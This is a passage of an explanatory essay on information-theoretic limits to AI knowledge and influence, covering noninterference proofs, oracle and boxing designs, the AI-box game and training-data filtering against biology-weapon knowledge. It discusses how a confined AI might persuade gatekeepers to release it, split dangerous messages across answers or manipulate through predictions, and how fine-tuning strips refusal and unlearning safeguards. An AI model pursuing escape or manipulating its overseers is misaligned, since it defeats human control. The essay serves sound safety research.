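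The claim is about probability, though. For any 128-bit key, there is a very short program that prints it, because the key can be written into the program. But if someone chooses the key at random and the program gets no information about the choice, the bound says its chance of printing the right key is at most 1 in 2¹²⁸.

### How to state that a channel is absent

If we rule out a behaviour because the AI lacks a secret, someone has to examine the AI's surroundings, rather than the AI itself, and show that the secret cannot reach it. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines the property they need to show, called *noninterference*. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see.

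They model a computer system as a machine that moves from state to state as users give it commands. Let *w* be any sequence of commands from any users, and let *p*(*w*) be the same sequence with all the commands from group G deleted. Write view(*u*, *w*) for what user *u* sees after the sequence *w*. Then G does not interfere with group G′ if

view(*u*, *w*) = view(*u*, *p*(*w*))

for every sequence *w* and every user *u* in G′.

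For the company's password, G would be the people who handle it and G′ would contain only the assistant. Noninterference then means that the assistant sees exactly what it would have seen if those people had never used the system. Goguen and Meseguer give a similar example with a file. If the file didn't exist at the start, and the commands for creating, changing and deleting it do not interfere with a user, then the system will always report to that user that the file doesn't exist, whatever anyone else has done with it.

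Each pair of groups needs its own check. Even if A does not interfere with B, and B does not interfere with C, A may still interfere with C through a direct connection.

Rice's theorem also applies to the software that encloses an AI, since that software is itself a program, and no procedure can establish noninterference for every such program. But engineers choose the enclosure and can keep it simple enough to prove its properties. CSER's reply cites a proof that an operating system was correctly implemented. SRI, the research institute where Goguen and Meseguer worked, reports that noninterference has served as a formal basis for military systems that handle several levels of classified information. The 1982 paper also calls for proof that the running code matches the design, in addition to proof that the design is secure.

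A system often can't satisfy complete noninterference and still do its job. As Smith notes, a password checker has to reject wrong passwords, and every rejection reveals something about the right one. An election has to publish its result. In such cases some information must get through, so the question is how many bits, and the guessing bound applies again.

### What the proofs take for granted

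The proofs assume that the list of channels is complete, and that assumption can be false. Goguen and Meseguer's model treats everything the system shows a user as part of that user's view, and they acknowledge that people may also learn things outside the system. If a designer forgets that the assistant can observe, say, the timing of someone's keystrokes, the proof will still be valid, but the secret may leak.

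The secret must also be independent of everything the system has observed taken together, not just of each item separately. Nobody can learn anything about the PIN from the encrypted message 2327 alone or the key 8356 alone, but anyone who has both can recover 4071. Noninterference doesn't prevent this if the system is allowed to see both. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly exclude cases where someone infers forbidden information from permitted information. For a password or a key, the simplest remedy is to generate it at random, with a generator whose workings the system has never seen. Independence is much harder to establish for most facts about the world, because they don't come from a random generator.

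Finally, the system must not be able to check guesses at will. The kind of answer it gets matters as much as the number of answers. Smith compares a password checker, which reports only whether a guess is right, with a program that reports whether the secret is larger than the guess. Either answer gives at most one bit of information, but a wrong password eliminates a single possibility, while a comparison can eliminate half of those that remain. A system can therefore find a 128-bit key exactly with 128 comparisons, whereas after 128 wrong passwords almost every possible key remains.

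If a program can make unlimited guesses against a password checker, it can find a short secret without any intelligence. It will find any four-digit PIN by trying all 10,000 possibilities. If the checker locks after three wrong attempts, a simple script and the most capable model have the same 3 in 10,000 chance of finding a random PIN.

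## How much can a system work out from what it already has?

The thousandth prime number is 7919. A system that has never come across it can still find it by testing one number after another until it has counted a thousand primes. It cannot work out a random four-digit PIN by arithmetic, because the PIN is a *contingent* fact, meaning one that could have been otherwise. The system can learn the PIN only from something that the choice of PIN affected. The prime follows from the definition of a prime number, so anyone who knows the definition and has time for the arithmetic has no uncertainty about it, and the bounds on guessing a secret do not apply.

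Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), an essay by a theoretical physicist, argues that a valid proof settles a mathematical question whatever the universe is like, whereas a flawless physical theory may describe a universe other than ours. Physicists have several mathematical frameworks for quantum gravity, which would reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics, but no experiment to decide between them. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran proposed another framework in an 83-page preprint written with extensive help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Reactions were mixed, according to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026). Even if the mathematics holds up, physicists will still need a measurement to tell whether the framework describes our universe.

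### Results that nobody put in the training data

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned to play Go better than any human without seeing any games played by people. Its developers gave it the rules and a learning procedure. It played against itself, and after each batch of games it adjusted a network that suggested moves and estimated who was winning. Its training data contained no Go strategy, but that would have been a poor reason to conclude that it could not play.

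AI has since produced new results in mathematics, which is more open-ended than a game like Go with fixed rules and a clear winner. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is at least as hard as solving any problem whose answers are easy to check. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Unlike AlphaZero, the AI had presumably learned a great deal from people's earlier work, but its training data could not have included a proof of the conjecture because nobody had one.

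Something similar holds for calculations in physics. *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a test of 50 unpublished research problems that would each take a world-class expert most of a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49, for less than $3 each on average. In several cases the physicists marked its answer wrong and then found the mistake in their own solution. Cutting off internet access made little difference to the models' accuracy. The problems called for known methods, not new discoveries, and the physicists could not fully rule out help from the training data. The one problem Astra missed was to find the differential equation behind a given curve, and the question was ambiguous. Recovering a law from its effects is a different task from calculating with it, because more than one law may fit.

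### What computation adds

This seems to conflict with the data processing inequality, under which no calculation can add information to the data it starts from. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) treats the conflict as an apparent paradox. AlphaZero's rules and learning procedure fit into a short program, while the trained network holds megabytes of information about the game. By Shannon's measure, running the program created almost none of that information.

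Their answer is that Shannon's measure assumes an observer with unlimited time to compute. For an observer with limited time, a program and the result of running it for thousands of hours are quite different things to have. To measure what such an observer can learn from data X, they consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the possible data within a time limit T. They then pick the one that minimises

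|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is the average number of bits it takes to specify the data once one has the program. The length of the winning program is the *epiplexity* of the data, which is the structure that the observer can learn. The second term is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that still looks random to that observer.

Take a secure random-number generator that stretches a 128-bit seed into a million bits. By Shannon's measure the output has at most 128 bits of entropy, because the seed determines everything. An observer without the time to search for the seed can't tell the output from a million coin flips, so its time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits and its epiplexity is close to zero. Here computation has produced a lot of apparent randomness and nothing to learn. (The proofs assume that functions exist which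 are easy to compute and hard to reverse, as most cryptographers believe.)

Computation can also produce structure. Finzi and colleagues experimented with rows of 64 cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict the row after 48 steps from the starting row:

- Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so 48 steps merely move the row along. The models learned this almost at once.
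- Under rule 30, they made no progress.
- Under rule 54, they improved slowly and kept improving as they got more compute.

The rules are equally short and cost about the same to run, but only rule 54 produced much that a model could learn.

This is all consistent with the data processing inequality, which limits what a calculation can reveal about something outside it. AlphaZero could learn any amount about Go by playing against itself, but nothing about which opponent it would face next. How much an observer can still learn also depends on what it already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a risk model that learns about market crises from a simulator. If someone gives the model the simulator's code, the amount of structure left for it to discover can fall sharply.

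If a fact can be derived from what a system already has, the only ground for claiming that the system cannot know it is that it lacks the computation to derive it. That is a weaker ground than a missing observation, because Finzi and colleagues expect that a system with more computation can generally learn more structure from the same dataset.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Most facts about the world fall somewhere between a random PIN, which can't be inferred from other facts, and a prime, which can be calculated. They can be partly inferred from other facts, and a cleverer observer can infer more from the same evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a famously strong version of this claim in the story *That Alien Message* (2008). Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would have general relativity as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame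 of a falling apple, though it might still favour Newton's theory. Yudkowsky added that it might even guess general relativity from one frame, if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal set out to refute this. A few frames would reveal a good deal, including that solid objects exist in three dimensions and can accelerate. But they would not show that masses attract each other. By Newton's law, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move little more than a billionth of a metre towards the other in ten seconds, and a light breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder than the other apple pulls on it. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

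Simpler explanations also fit the frames. The ground might pull on everything equally, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view. The spaceship explanation is close to Einstein's starting point. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* describes how he imagined a physicist in an accelerating lift in space, who could not tell the acceleration from gravity. The apple and the grass pictured in titotal's essay are computer graphics, made by software that contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

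Yudkowsky's defenders can reply in terms of description length. An ideal reasoner might give a hypothesis that takes L bits to write down a starting weight of 2^(−L), so that each extra bit halves it. Observations then shift the balance between hypotheses A and B as follows:

log₂(odds of A over B) = (L_B − L_A) + log₂(P(data | A)/P(data | B)).

The laws of general relativity might fit into less than a kilobyte, and three images can hold megabytes, so there seems to be more than enough data to justify a theory of that length.

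The last term, however, counts only evidence on which the two theories disagree, not the size of the image files. Three frames cover about a tenth of a second, in which an apple falls some 5 centimetres. Near the Earth's surface, the predictions of relativity differ from Newton's by around one part in a billion, which over that distance is less than the width of an atom. The last term is therefore practically zero. The observations that separated the theories were astronomical. Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, and starlight passing the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian estimate.

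The remaining comparison is between the lengths of the two theories' descriptions. Newton's law looks shorter to most people, but Einstein's equation is also short in a language that already includes the geometry of curved space. Changing the language alters every description length by at most a fixed amount, which stops mattering once there are enough data but could decide the ranking when there are only three frames. General relativity is also a much more natural guess for someone who already accepts special relativity, but the evidence for special relativity came from experiments on light and electromagnetism that the webcam did not film.

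There is a further difficulty, which seems to me the harder one for the defenders, if only because it's so easy to forget.

To predict pixels, a hypothesis based on physical laws must also specify that there is a camera, how it encodes colour, that it sits on a planet and that the planet has apples. These linking rules probably take far more bits than the laws do. A hypothesis that only describes a red patch moving down the screen in growing steps needs none of them, so a reasoner that penalises every bit equally may prefer it. Defenders reply that the linking rules might fit into a few megabytes, and that the physical hypothesis could shorten the description of a gigabyte of video by more than that. Nobody has done the calculation, but the reply is plausible for long and varied footage, in which one set of laws has to account for shadows, splashes and swinging branches, and implausible for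 three frames.

Yudkowsky's wording allows a weaker reading. A reasoner that starts out considering every short hypothesis is already considering general relativity before the first frame arrives. On that reading the claim is true, but it would be true even if the reasoner never saw the apple.

### The Einstein test

As titotal concedes, no real AI system has as little data as the one in the story. Language models learn from what people have already observed and written down, so a fairer experiment is possible. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 to see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI [artificial general intelligence]", Hassabis said, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. He predicts that a system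 will pass within ten years, according to El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026). A year earlier, Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld's *The Einstein Test* (2025) had used the same name for a test of whether machines can produce disruptive insights.

A lack of information cannot rule out a system passing the test, because Einstein developed general relativity with the information available at the time. The 1911 cutoff even makes the test somewhat easier, since it includes his 1907 idea about gravity and acceleration.

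So far no model has passed. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026) summarises a *Nature* report on several attempts. The independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model, Machina Mirabilis, on text from before 1900 and described to it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed, and tended to imitate the phrasing of old physics texts without following the physics.

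Hla also gave the model Einstein's lift thought experiment, but it still did not produce the theory. Zahavy, who denies that language models can make the leap behind such an experiment, concedes that a modern one could plausibly do the deductions that follow. The failure of Hla's model may therefore have more to do with weak reasoning than with an inability to make such leaps.

These models are small. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained on 54 billion tokens. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) lists Talkie, trained on 260 billion tokens published before 1930, among the largest. Developers train leading modern models on many trillions. A modern model told to ignore everything after 1911 can't replace a model trained only on old text, because the instruction does not reliably remove later knowledge. If a model passed the test, the result would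 need careful checking too, since later facts can leak into old text. Nick Levine and colleagues found that their 1930 model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

Another experiment used no old text. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws, to see whether it would find the law of gravity. According to Zhang, it produced a different law for each system, all of them wrong. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, the study's lead author, Keyon Vafa, says the team asked only whether AI has so far progressed from making good predictions to understanding the world, not whether it can.

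### When small errors grow

Even a system that knows the right laws may be unable to predict what will happen if the process is *chaotic*, meaning that small uncertainties grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson (2023) use this in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* to argue that performance on some tasks has a limit that no amount of intelligence can raise. Their standard example is weather forecasting, where detailed simulations do worse after about ten days than a guess based on the historical climate of the place.

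Suppose that someone wants to predict where a drifting buoy will be, and that any error in its position doubles every day. If the error starts at *e* and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches *E*, the forecast lasts

log₂(*E*/*e*) days.

With a starting error of 1 metre and a limit of 1 kilometre, a forecast of the buoy's position lasts about 10 days. Measuring the position to the nearest millimetre, a thousand times more precisely, adds only another 10 days. A starting error the width of an atom would give about 43 days in total. A 90-day forecast would need a starting error of less than a billionth of the width of a proton.

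The formula also gives the number of bits of useful information in a measurement. A measurement a thousand times finer than the limit supplies about 10 bits about the position, and one is lost each day as the error doubles. A better forecaster can avoid losing more to faulty equations or sloppy arithmetic, but it can't supply bits that the instrument never recorded.

This limit on prediction applies more to particular outcomes than to general patterns. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next spring, but the average rainfall for that month is fairly predictable. Heninger and Johnson add that the statistics of some chaotic systems also change unpredictably. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate, though they regard the extent as an open question.

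Chaos limits forecasting much more than it limits control. A system that receives a drifting buoy's position every morning never needs to forecast more than a day ahead. If its task is to send a boat to collect the buoy, an error that grows from 1 metre to 2 by the next morning will hardly matter.

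## How far do limits on outputs bound a system's effects?

A system that knows where a buoy is must still send commands to steer a boat to it, so people can limit what the system achieves by limiting the commands it can send. In the 1950s, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out what such limits imply. His *law of requisite variety* concerns a regulator, such as a heating system, that is meant to keep something steady despite outside disturbances.

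Suppose a house faces eight kinds of weather, each of which would give it a different indoor temperature, and the heating has only two settings. As Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* explains, a regulator that reacts in the same way to two different disturbances gets two different results. At least four kinds of weather must share a setting, so at least four indoor temperatures remain possible. With each variety measured in bits, the law is

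V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K,

where V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) that of the regulator's responses and V(E) that of the results. K is the variety that disappears without the regulator's help. The house starts with 3 bits and the heating removes 1. Insulation that made the eight kinds of weather feel like four would remove another, leaving two temperatures.

People often quote the law without K, as a rule that a controller needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. Principia Cybernetica rejects that version, citing the bacterium as a counterexample. It can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet it finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment, because moving at random is usually enough to get it somewhere better. A short list of possible actions is therefore weak evidence that a system will achieve little.

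### What a controller gains by looking

Ashby's law counts a regulator's responses but leaves out what the regulator knows. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit that includes both. They compared controllers that act without observing anything, like a heater on a timer, with controllers that act on what they observe, like a thermostat. Let X be the state of the controlled thing beforehand, X′ its state afterwards and C the controller's choice of action. If entropy measures disorder, then

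H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X;C),

where B is the most that any controller could lower the entropy without looking. Each bit of information about X raises the limit by one bit.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and a controller that wants heads can either turn it over or leave it. If the controller can't see the coin, the odds stay even whatever it does, so B is zero. If it can see the coin, it turns over every tail, using one bit of information to remove one bit of disorder. A controller that misreads the coin one time in ten gets only 0.53 bits of information and removes only 0.53 bits of disorder. But if the controller can also swap the coin for one that is already heads up, it needs no information to guarantee heads, so B is one bit.

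Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gave a short proof. Consider only the occasions when the controller picks some particular action. On those occasions it does exactly what a blind controller would do if it always picked that action, so it lowers the entropy by at most B. The only difference is that X now has a narrower distribution. Averaging over all the actions gives

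H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − B.

H(X′) is at least as large as H(X′|C), and H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information I(X;C), so the theorem follows. Since the narrower distribution could be any distribution, B has to be the best blind result across all starting distributions, including ones that never occur in practice.

The theorem limits the total, but individual bits can contribute very different amounts. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, an introduction to the theorem, describes a game in which a computer picks a random five-bit string and a player enters a guess. If the guess is right, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The best player who sees none of the string leaves 4.94 bits of disorder, and the best player who sees the first bit leaves 4.85. According to the sequel, *Proof Explained*, a player who sees four bits leaves 2.83. Seeing the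 fifth bit removes all 2.83, more than seeing the first four removes in total.

*Proof Explained* also describes a harsher game, where a wrong guess makes the computer output a random string other than 00000. Suppose the player has narrowed the string down to two equally likely possibilities, neither of them 00000. One more bit of information would let the player remove the remaining bit of disorder. Without it, the player guesses wrong half the time, and the disorder rises by about 2.5 bits. The extra bit therefore makes a difference of about 3.5 bits. The theorem still holds because B is zero here, since a blind player facing only one possible string could always enter it and add no disorder.

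### A million bits behind a password

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, asked how much more a system can steer the world for each extra bit it observes. In Wentworth's measure, the system gets a random goal, and the amount of steering is the number of bits an onlooker could learn about that goal from the outcome. Wentworth conjectured that each observed bit adds at most one bit of steering, then found a counterexample with the help of Yair Halberstadt's suggestions.

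Imagine a channel that can carry a million bits, guarded by a random 50-bit password. The system sends a message along with a guess at the password. If the guess is right, the message goes through, and if it's wrong, the output is all zeros. A system without the password gets through with probability 2^(−50), so its expected throughput is about

2^(−50) × 1,000,000 ≈ 9 × 10^(−10) bits,

or roughly a billionth of a bit. A system that has seen the password can send about a million bits. Fifty bits of observation have multiplied its influence about a quadrillionfold.

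This is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd, who measure how much a system reduces disorder rather than how much control it has over the outcome. Without the password, the system almost always produces a string of zeros, so the outcome is nearly perfectly ordered even though the system has almost no control over it. The password lets the system choose among 2^1,000,000 outcomes but does practically nothing to reduce disorder. If the million bits instead started out random and the right password let the system overwrite them, the password would help to remove a million bits of disorder. But B would also be about a million, since it covers the case where the password is a known constant.

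A limit on what a system can send may depend on a limit on what it can learn. An engineer who tested this channel while the system lacked the password would correctly measure the channel's capacity as close to zero, but that measurement would become useless as soon as someone pasted the password into the system's instructions.

### Small choices with large effects

A message of *k* binary digits lets a system choose among at most 2ᵏ outcomes, but it doesn't limit how much each outcome matters. Suppose a government has decided to launch its missiles whenever a warning system reports an attack. The report carries one bit, and a false "yes" could start a war. The system would not have to build a missile or persuade anyone, because people had already built the missiles and decided to launch them on its report.

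*Goal directed optimisation requires information*, a 2026 extension of Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, comes closer to measuring success because it replaces disorder with distance from a chosen goal. In one of its examples, an agent has to go out suitably equipped for the weather. The new theorem can show that an agent which gets the umbrella right 99 per cent of the time knows something about the weather. The original theorem can't, because an agent could be perfectly orderly without any information about the weather by staying at home every day, though it would never succeed. But the new theorem still concerns how reliably a system can hit a target, and a system could hit a disastrous target as reliably as a harmless one.

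Replacing disorder with harm in the formula does not help either. The average harm a system causes is a weighted average over combinations of situation and action, so it cannot exceed the harm in the worst combination. For the warning system, we learn only that the average harm is no greater than the harm of the worst war.

A narrow channel provides a short list of possible messages. People who ask a yes-or-no question can work out what they would do after each answer, and decline to ask if either action looks dangerous. A patient team could review all 1,024 possible 10-bit answers, but not the more than one trillion possible 40-bit answers.

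### Machines that only answer questions

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers considered a much stricter form of confinement, a "leakproof" arrangement in which people would create an AI inside a simulated world and let nothing out until they had decided whether it was safe. He concluded that a truly leakproof system is impossible, or at least pointless, because a system that is useful to people must affect them somehow, and even watching it lets information out.

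Chalmers also wanted to keep information about people from reaching the AI. An AI far more intelligent than its makers could learn human psychology from human writing, then act in ways that would lead anyone watching to release it. Modern language models don't meet this condition, since their training data consists largely of human writing. Chalmers thought that an AI that intelligent would almost certainly get out if it wanted to, but still recommended simulated worlds for earlier and weaker systems.

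An *oracle*, an AI that can act only by answering questions, is a less isolated design. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) makes the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that an oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it wants to escape, and that at least one thing it could write would eventually get it released. The paper then proposes two designs.

Their *low-bandwidth oracle* can only choose from a list of answers that people believe are safe. To draw up the list, the designers might estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. For example, the oracle might pick the share that will do best over the coming week, for a reward of

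(|L| − r)/(|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of shares on the list and *r* is the rank that the chosen share turns out to have. The best share earns 1 and the worst earns 0.

The restriction works whatever the oracle's goals, provided the list is safe. But Armstrong and O'Rourke are concerned with escape, and an answer can do great harm even if nothing escapes. They also warn against questions where naming an outcome makes it likely, as when investors rush to buy the share the oracle picked, so that its answer partly determines the result it was supposed to predict.

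The list also has to cover any message that people assemble from several answers. Suppose messages of up to 5 bits are safe and a question has 1,024 possible answers, or 10 bits. Asking two oracles for 5 bits each could produce a dangerous 10-bit message, even though each half is on the safe list. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow this only if people can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. The oracle must also pursue only its next reward, or it could spread a dangerous message over many answers.

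### An answer that nobody reads

The *counterfactual oracle* can write as much as it likes. Occasionally, at random, an *erasure* happens: the system hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens in the world, and scores the answer automatically. The rest of the time, the oracle shuts down with no reward before anyone reads what it wrote. If F is the quantity it has to predict and *o* is its answer, its reward could be

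R = −I_E (F − *o*)²,

plus a constant to keep rewards positive when an erasure happens, where I_E is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. The best answer is then the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads the prediction. A manipulative answer earns nothing, since the oracle can only score when it has no readers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. In the simulation, publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. For a company that would have made 6 if nobody read the prediction, the network learned to predict 6. When people read that prediction, the company made 7.8. An oracle rewarded for accurate published predictions could predict 10.5, and the company would then make 10.5. The network's error fell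 to zero when its predictions were erased before anyone read them, but not when they were published, as the design intends.

For many questions, people want to know what would happen if nobody read the answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks hopes the warning will prove false because people acted on it. In the paper's version of the oracle, answers are erased only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning, so nobody has to throw away real answers.

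The counterfactual oracle relies much less on restricted access than the low-bandwidth one does. People read most of its answers, which can be long enough to persuade them. The argument that it won't manipulate anyone depends on it caring only about its reward. A system that wanted to escape for some other reason would have ample opportunity to try. The design is therefore safe only if a kind-based claim about the system's motives is true.

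### Two hours with a gatekeeper

Many people had suggested keeping a dangerous AI isolated inside a computer. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky replied that "Humans are not secure systems" and that a superintelligence would persuade someone to release it through what it wrote. To support this, Yudkowsky played the AI in a series of text conversations with people who were sure they would refuse.

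*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* summarises the game's rules. The two players talk for two hours, and the AI player wins if the gatekeeper knowingly agrees to release the AI. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing their agreement doesn't count. Yudkowsky won the first two games, in March and July 2002, against Nathan Russell and David McFadzean. According to *AI-box experiment*, a wiki article that quotes Yudkowsky, he won one of three later games for higher stakes and lost the other two.

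Three wins out of five is very little evidence about how often the tactic works. Even if the games were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent, and they weren't, since the gatekeepers volunteered. The players also kept their conversations secret, so nobody else can tell what persuaded the gatekeepers. A gatekeeper might have given in because doing so cost only ten or twenty dollars and would make other people take the danger seriously, which are reasons a real gatekeeper would not have.

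Other players have had mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI. A commenter on *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* suggests that a gatekeeper can decide beforehand to answer every argument with a refusal for the full two hours. That would probably work in the game, but it would be harder to keep up for years with a system offering cures for diseases, the kind of offer Chalmers had in mind.

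The wins count against the claim that no text could persuade a determined person to open the box, since at least three people who expected to refuse opened it. They are much weaker evidence about narrow channels, because a player typing 40 words a minute could send nearly 5,000 words in two hours. Printed English carries very roughly one bit per letter, so this comes to something like 25,000 bits. A single letter could not persuade anyone to open the box, so there must be some length below which even a superintelligence would fail. Nobody knows what that length is, and Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle requires an estimate of it.

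### Is a safe channel too narrow to be useful?

Chalmers's objection that a leakproof system would be pointless is weaker against an oracle that can send a few bits. A short answer can be very valuable for the same reason it can be very dangerous. If chemists have 1,024 candidate drugs and can test only one, 10 bits are enough to specify which one. A malicious oracle could pick the worst candidate, but it couldn't invent a new poison, and the chemists would test its choice before giving it to patients.

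It also helps if people can judge an answer without trusting the oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest testing whether an oracle is good at choosing research projects by funding its choice alongside a project picked at random, and rewarding the oracle for the difference. In mathematics, a simple program could check a long proof and report only that it is valid. If the checker is sound, the oracle can decide whether to supply a proof but cannot get a false theorem accepted. Mathematicians would learn that the theorem is true but would not see the ideas in the proof, which are often what they want most.

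The objection is right about much other work. A thousand-line program can't fit into 10 bits unless people have already written 1,024 programs for the oracle to choose from, and an assistant that answers customers' letters has to write whole letters. Companies make money from this kind of work, so they have a strong reason to allow longer outputs.

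## Can dangerous knowledge be kept out of a model by filtering its training data?

A model that can write letters and programs could also write instructions for making a weapon, if it knew how. Developers worry about biological weapons in particular. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

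*Data filtering* means removing text on chosen subjects before training a model. If it works, it supports the access-based claim that the model can't explain something because it never read about it. But a model can partly infer missing biology from the remaining text, which it couldn't do with a random password, so only experiments can show how much a filter achieves.

Filtering matters most for *open-weight* models. Their developers publish the models' internal numbers, called weights or parameters, so anyone can download a model, run it without the developer's safeguards and train it further.

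### Hidden knowledge and missing knowledge

Developers can also work on a finished model. They can train it to refuse certain questions, or they can use *unlearning*, which alters the weights so that the model does badly on a subject. Either way, they start with a model that has already learned the subject, and a few hundred steps of further training are usually enough to undo the work. (A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of text.)

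An experiment by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, suggests why. They took models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text, and fine-tuned them on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. The protection soon stopped working. The articles could hardly have taught the models any dangerous biology, so the models must have had the knowledge all along. The same fine-tuning did not produce this knowledge in models trained on filtered data, which would have to get it from an outside source.

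### A list of 6,178 terms

To build their filter, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model pick out technical terms from about 15,000 papers on sensitive biology, and kept 6,178 of the terms. About 92 per cent of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. A small language model fine-tuned to recognise the subject could then read the rest and remove only what looked relevant. Building and running both stages took 0.83 per cent as much compute as training the model.

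On its own, the word list caught 98 per cent of the relevant documents in a varied test set, but more than half of the documents it flagged were irrelevant. The strictest version of the filter removed everything the list flagged, which was 8.42 per cent of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final stage.

The researchers trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They then tested it on WMDP-Bio, which asks multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the original test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they showed the model one answer at a time and recorded which one it assigned the highest probability. Random guessing would score 25 per cent on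 either version.

| Filter | Options shown together | Options shown separately | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with the second program added in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and second program throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

When the models saw the options separately, filtering reduced their scores to about the level of guessing. They did somewhat better with the options side by side, perhaps because comparing answers gives clues. General knowledge, averaged over four standard tests, barely changed. But the unfiltered model had scored only 43 per cent, so the filter didn't have much knowledge to remove.

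The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject, more than ten times what earlier safeguards could withstand. But 305 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the text used in the original training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) treats it as roughly the amount needed to restore the lost performance, and estimates that the computing would cost less than $100.

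Their estimate assumes that someone already has suitable text, and O'Brien and colleagues think obtaining it is the real obstacle. Producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. They admit that nobody knows how the effort put into assembling such material relates to how well it would work.

Filtering has been much less successful against bad behaviour than against knowledge. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data, and their models were sometimes easier to prompt into producing toxic text than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to try to comply with a harmful request, whereas a scientific fact may appear in only a small share of documents. If they are right, filtering can help show that a model lacks certain knowledge,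 but it gives little evidence of what the model would tend to do if it had that knowledge.

### Medicine, one token at a time

Filtering out whole documents loses useful text and still leaves some of the targeted material behind. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that only about 23 per cent of the documents in their collection of educational web pages contained no medical tokens. In the documents that a classifier marked as medical, only about half of the tokens were medical. The phrases left in the remaining documents can be enough for a model to learn from. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, picked up basic French from phrases quoted in English documents.

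Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to be good at the dangerous subjects themselves. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. In the most effective version, they replaced every medical token with a placeholder that the model never learned to predict.

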